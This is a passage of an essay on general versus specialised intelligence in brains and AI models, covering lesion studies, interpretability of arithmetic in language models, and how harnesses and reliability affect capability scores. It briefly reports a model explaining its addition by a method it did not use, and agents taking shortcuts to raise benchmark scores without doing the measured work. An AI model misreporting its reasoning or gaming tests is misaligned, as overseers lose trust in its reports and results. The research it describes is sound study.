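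The neuroscientist John Duncan studies a second set of regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres. He calls it the multiple-demand network because it becomes more active as tasks get harder, whether they are spatial, verbal or mathematical. Duncan connects it with fluid intelligence. *Binet’s Error* describes how he came to this view by puzzling over why damage to the frontal lobes often leaves a person's IQ unchanged. He suggested that IQ tests also measure crystallised knowledge, which can survive the damage.

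Frontal damage can cause what Duncan calls goal neglect. In his test, pairs of letters and digits flash past, and the person has to read out only the letters on one side, switching sides on a cue. People can understand and remember these instructions and still fail to follow them.

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* provides the largest body of patient evidence here. It compared 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and damage on the right had a larger effect than damage on the left. Since most people depend mainly on the left hemisphere for language, this fits the view that language and fluid intelligence rely on separate networks.

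Damage to the multiple-demand network also has to spare language for a full double dissociation. *Integrated brain connectivity analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* cites lesion evidence that links this network specifically to fluid intelligence rather than language alone. This half of the dissociation is less secure, because almost all earlier lesion studies of fluid intelligence were small and inconclusive, according to *Graph lesion-deficit mapping*.

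The first half is enough to show that a general system can have a specialised part. People have general intelligence on the working definition, and they can lose their language areas and still keep many of their other abilities.

The multiple-demand network may not be the general component that Fodor thought a mind must have, because it could help with every kind of task without being able to do any of them alone. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that complex behaviour requires people to select and assemble the right components at each stage of a task. If the network does this, it may be specialised for organising other parts of the brain, and it could not multiply, for example, without areas that recognise digits and remember what they mean.

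### How language models add

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, they found two paths working at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer by treating the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, which gave about 92. The other dealt only with last digits. It contained a feature that works like the addition-table entry for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which indicated that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

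The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the school method, but it doesn't match what they found by tracing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. A system's account of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence about whether it used a specialised part.

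Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent numbers. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a straight line, where larger numbers lie further along, and on several circles. The circles' main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a circle of period T, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/T. A line and a circle together make a coil, or helix.

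A model could add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock:

2π*a*/T + 2π*b*/T = 2π(*a* + *b*)/T

For 36 + 59 on the circle of period 10, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at 5. On the circle of period 100, the two numbers come to 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. (The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, but the straight line could.)

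To check that GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark erased only the part of its internal state that held the helix. This affected its addition about as much as erasing the entire state at that point. They also found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer and later layers convert it into a number. But they could not isolate the exact step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that a model may use several methods at once.

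Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had described the same ability very differently in an earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules of thumb. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the chance of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

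The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe many of the important neurons as reading positions on the helix. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could be one step in such a process, so the teams' disagreement is partly about whether the combined process counts as an algorithm. But similar representations don't prove that two models work alike. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can develop the same periodic patterns for numbers and still differ fundamentally in how those patterns function.

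These models still made mistakes in arithmetic despite having specialised neurons. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. So mistakes in arithmetic don't show that a system lacks a specialised part for it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the same "6 plus 9" feature outside plain sums. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature helped the model predict that an observation would end at minute 45, given that it began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

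For short sums, this looks most like case B. But the part formed while the model learned to predict text, so it is closer to an addition table that a person has memorised than to a calculator handed to an accountant. These studies looked at sums that the models answer immediately. A model that writes out a long multiplication line by line might rely much more on a general ability to follow a plan, which would bring it closer to case C.

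Before the addition features can help with a citation, the model has to recognise that the year depends on a sum and pick out the right numbers. This part of the process matters most for generality, but the tracing shows less about it than about any other part. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining how the model does it to future work.

### Separate parts for language and reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied Fedorenko's method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and identified the 1% of units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the made-up words. They then disabled those units in ten models. One model had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but after the units were disabled it mostly repeated the word "fool". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not change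 its answer.

The researchers had less success with reasoning and social understanding. They looked for units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, and for units that responded to stories about false beliefs. Disabling the arithmetic units had the expected effect on reasoning in only three of the ten models, and disabling the false-belief units had the expected effect on social understanding in four.

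In the language experiment, a model without its language units also could no longer understand the questions, so it failed every task posed in words. An examiner can test the reasoning of a patient who has lost language by writing down a sum or pointing to a puzzle. But these models took in only text, so their failures couldn't show whether they could still reason.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got much clearer results with larger models and more selective damage. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. For each task they made pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons were responsible for the difference. They then disabled the top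 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on all the others.

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same area | Fall in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These figures are averages over six models, and they show a set of double dissociations. When Han and colleagues disabled neurons for language tasks, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. When they disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions but still wrote grammatically. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain this, because the undamaged models' average scores were between 81% and 85% in all four areas.

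The more selective damage probably explains why these models could still understand the questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units that respond to sentences in general, whereas many of the neurons that Han and colleagues disabled mattered for a particular choice, such as between "is" and "are" after "the keys".

Han and colleagues also examined GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions reflect how the better models solve problems, not just differences in vocabulary. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, though, so newer ones might be organised differently.

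### What a located part leaves open

A neuron can respond strongly to one kind of input without being necessary for it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites work by Le and Li on neurons that seemed specific to one language because they were most active for it. Intervening on these neurons directly had almost no effect specific to that language. Disabling a part or changing its activity is therefore better evidence of what it does than watching it.

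Disabling part of a model can also make that part look unused when the model normally relies on it. If the model has two routes to an answer, as with Austin, blocking one may leave the answer unchanged because the other still works. Similarly, an accountant whose calculator breaks may get the same totals on paper.

Many tasks can also share one part. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that helps add numbers, and the model also uses its addition machinery to reason about cycles such as the days of the week. Someone who found these neurons while studying calendars might mistake them for a part specific to calendars. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a sparse set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. Even if a model failed at every task without such neurons, they would not have to be the source of its general ability,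 since a computer also fails at every task without its power supply.

Finding a specialised part doesn't show whether the rest of the system is general. Han and colleagues mention an image-recognition network that researchers trained on both faces and objects. It developed a separate part for each, though no one designed it to. The whole network is still narrow, because it can only recognise pictures. Researchers could find a perfect double dissociation by disabling each part in turn, but they would learn nothing about general intelligence from it.

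## Does the distinction matter when AI capability is assessed?

Most people who assess an AI system can't look inside it, and many don't need to. A company that wants software for one unchanging job mainly needs to know how often it gets that job right. Someone who wants to predict how a system will handle new tasks, or what it could do with different tools, has more reason to care what produces its results.

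### Buying for one fixed task

In November 2026, Partly (2026), a company that makes AI for car repair, announced that its specialised model, Interpreter 3, had beaten general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Interpreter 3 identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars, compared with 4 in every 20 for the best general model. Its first choice of part was right 75% of the time, compared with 63% for the best general model. It passed uncertain cases to a person and never named the wrong car variant.

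A garage that needs only this can ignore the question of general intelligence. It should still check the numbers carefully, because they come from the seller and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. Partly's test used 250 cars, so Interpreter 3 must have named about 237 of them without a mistake. A system that got one car in 80 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of naming that many without a mistake.

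The result is a poorer guide to what general models can do. They had a vehicle identification number and the open web, while Interpreter 3 could also use licensed data from more than 50 vehicle brands. A general model with the same data might have done much better. That doesn't help a garage that can't get the data, but it weakens the result as evidence that general models are bad at identifying cars.

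A buyer also needs to know more than a system's average success rate. Suppose two systems each process 80% of an office's invoices correctly. One always succeeds with certain kinds of invoice and always fails with the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success with every invoice. Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues measure consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the chance of success on a given task. The first system scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. The first is much easier to work with, because the office can learn which invoices to give to a clerk. With the second, somebody has to check every invoice, and the chance of five correct invoices in a row is about one in three.

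Reliability can also fall a long way before a system reaches the limit of what it can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

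METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the curve for Mythos Preview passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, it reaches 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about four minutes. A 50% horizon of 16 hours is therefore little assurance for someone who needs a job done correctly 99 times in 100. The 95% and 99% figures are rough extrapolations, since the shape of the curve near 100% depends on a few surprising failures. METR also warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly about software, so the figures show how reliability changes with task length but are little evidence of breadth.

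### When the tasks change

A system's record on a fixed task is not enough to assess it when the task is likely to change. Two more invoice systems, again with invented numbers, illustrate this. The first uses templates for familiar layouts and gets 99% of those invoices right, but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The second reads every invoice the same way and gets 93% right whatever the layout.

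This year, nine invoices in ten have a familiar layout. The template system reads 99% of those correctly and 40% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is about 93%, and a buyer who looks only at that figure can't tell the two systems apart. Next year the office takes on new suppliers, and half the invoices have unfamiliar layouts. The template system's accuracy falls to about 70%, while the other system's stays at 93%.

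The buyer could have learned of the risk by knowing how the systems work, or equally well from separate results for familiar and unfamiliar layouts. The buyer needs evidence about the conditions on which success depends, and knowledge of the mechanism is one source of it. That knowledge is especially useful when nobody can yet test the systems under the new conditions.

### One model, two scores

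An assessor also has to decide what counts as the system. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, a new language model from OpenAI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

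The scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the player won 60% of the games. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

The difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that the model can continue ("compaction").

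| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figures that attracted attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At any one setting, the gap is still at least 35 points. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the Standard harness.

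According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker intended it to have. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had made the case for the second kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders were surprised by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%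 to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. They argue that these settings better reflect real use, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex have them too.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. If each company chose its own harness, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better harness. But a shared harness may hold back one model more than another, so the model that scores higher may not be the more capable one.

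People can easily confuse the two kinds of score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many reports then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the error and admits that TNW's launch coverage had made it too. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The record in July had been 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

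### What the harness added

TNW's title overstates the harness's contribution. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every line of a long multiplication would often get it wrong. She would do much better if she could remember it, but nobody would say that her memory had done the arithmetic. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

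Other harnesses contribute much more or much less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" that the foundation itself entered in April 2026, with "maximum human intelligence" built in. It scored 95.3% on the public games, months before any model came close to that score on the official test. OpenClaw, a harness that had memory and could run code, scored 5.2% on the same games.

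The 95.3% score is close to Astra's 99.9%, but it is much weaker evidence about the model involved, because people had put their own intelligence into the harness. Stuart Armstrong raised this difficulty about ready-made skills that someone adds to a system. An assessor therefore has to check what a harness contains as well as how much it raises the score.

Sometimes the system builds its own tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and patrolling guards, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers couldn't run code. But like the accountant's spreadsheet, these tools are evidence about their maker, because Astra had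 to understand an unfamiliar game before it could write them.

None of this makes Astra's near-perfect score a sign of narrowness. The games in the main test are not public, so the model couldn't have learned their solutions from published copies. ARC Prize accepts that some information may still leak over time, because it has to send the games to outside companies. A system has to learn quickly to succeed so consistently in unfamiliar games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

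ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours isn't like that, and a high score in the games can't show how Astra would do at either.

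### Judging what a system could do

A risk assessor has to consider what people could do with an AI system, and they may use it differently from how the assessor did. An assessor who had tried only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra's ability to learn new games. The model was the same in both tests, and anyone able to change a few settings could have got the better performance.

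A risk assessor has reason to try several harnesses and pay most attention to the best result. Even that result is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better harness. A buyer who will use the model through a plain interface should instead expect the performance it shows there, however well it does elsewhere.

The problem is greatest when a product offers only a small part of what the model inside it can do, just as a narrow interface can hide the general abilities of a person behind it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) allows for this by defining models and systems separately. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI *model* displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. A general-purpose AI *system* is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

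Suppose a company takes a general-purpose model and builds an assistant that answers questions about payslips and refuses everything else. The assistant is probably not a general-purpose system, but the model inside it is still general-purpose. If the company removed the restriction, it might quickly have a general-purpose system. Reliability doesn't count against generality on either definition, and the word "competently" suggests it counts in favour.

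### The dispute over present systems

The same disagreement about what produces a successful performance runs through the debate over whether current AI has general intelligence. Chen and Belkin, with Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that some systems already do. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that we judge other people by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They think we should judge machines in the same way, and they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. A calculator doesn't build up this kind of evidence, because it succeeds only at arithmetic.

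The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under the *Daily Nous* article that a look-up table like Block's could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. He also argued that judging people and machines by different standards is not mere bias. In his view, we understand intelligence first from what we do ourselves, and we attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something similar. It is therefore relevant evidence that an answer came from a normal human brain without help from a phone. He compared this to buying an apple. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that it grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough if she knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

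Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer is evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a machine's abilities may not come in the combinations we know from people, but this is only a reason to be less certain. To show that a machine's success won't extend to new tasks, a critic needs to suggest another, testable explanation for the success. For example, a model may have memorised the answers to published exam questions, but this is much less plausible for games that the testers have kept private.

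Maudlin accepts that a look-up table for conversation would be too large to build, but replies that his point is conceptual. He adds that language models show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Another reader asked Maudlin whether any results could persuade him that a machine was intelligent if it produced them in a very different way from people. Maudlin answered that results alone could not. Testing would therefore not settle this part of the dispute, which is about what the word "intelligence" means. If a machine did well at every kind of task, Maudlin could deny that it was intelligent and still expect it to do well at the next one.

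Other readers raised objections that matter for some purposes and not for others:

- Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked it a question. This is close to Deutsch's disagreement with people who define general intelligence by test results. It matters to a company that wants a system to run a project unsupervised, and hardly at all to one that wants its questions answered.
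- The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected that children learn language from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues had replied in advance that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but if both players had to learn a new game by Friday, most people would bet on the quick learner.
- A reader using the name nikolasdi argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, while a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable". This turns premise 2 around, because it treats *un*predictability as the bad sign. It also goes too far, since Zhou and colleagues could predict fairly well which questions a model would get wrong.

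### Degrees of generality

Assessors can avoid much of this dispute by reporting how general a system is and how well it performs, without judging whether it is intelligent. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale with five levels of performance above Level 0: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a Superhuman one does better than everyone. They apply the levels separately to narrow and general systems. In 2023 they classed the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only Emerging.

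Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and rate four properties of AI agents separately: generality (on five levels), autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy, meaning how much an agent can affect its surroundings. An agent that always does one simple job without supervision would score high for autonomy and low for generality.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose asking how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. They start with a model's average performance over a range of tasks, but note that two models can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore plot a model's successes against task difficulty, and count it as more general if its successes are closer together on that scale. Their formula for generality is 1/*S*, where *S* measures how widely the successes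 are spread.

Dhar and colleagues would need to report the difficulty of the tasks along with this number. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 1.2, although the second can do everything the first can and more. An assessor also has to choose a difficulty scale that suits the purpose. In the invoice example, an unfamiliar layout would have to count as harder than a familiar one, or the assessor would miss the template system's weakness.

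### What an evaluation should report

Assessors can prevent many of these misunderstandings by stating what they tested, whatever scale they use. ARC Prize's evaluation of Astra includes most of the necessary information.

| What to state | ARC Prize's main tests of Astra |
|---|---|
| The system's boundary | Astra at a named level of effort, with one of two named harnesses |
| Its tools | None declared; ARC Prize leaves tools off unless it states otherwise |
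| The range of tasks | Unfamiliar turn-based games with fixed rules, from a set that is not public |
| Its reliability | A score from one run at each setting |

The last row is the weakest. ARC Prize uses a single run, so the results don't show how much Astra's score would vary if it played the same games again. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could be luck, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large and regular to be luck.

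For a system that uses tools, it also helps to report how well it chooses them. *Defining AI Agents* describes a "Tool Dexterity Index", which gives a system 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An accountant who had ten chances to use her calculator, used it well seven times, misused it once and twice worked on paper when the calculator would have been better would score 0.5. The score would show how well she chooses tools, which her totals might not, and this would be especially useful if she later had to use other tools.

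Assessors should also look at how a system got its results. The same survey describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. It runs agents through a shared harness on nine benchmarks, records their costs and analyses their logs automatically, partly because agents often use shortcuts to raise their scores without doing the work the test was meant to measure.

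A good report on the sealed box could be very short: "The box and its contents, including any person or calculator, correctly multiplied all 1,000 pairs of six-digit numbers we gave it. We tested nothing else." A client who wants the box to multiply more numbers needs little more than this, and one considering asking it about a piano can see that the testers didn't try that.
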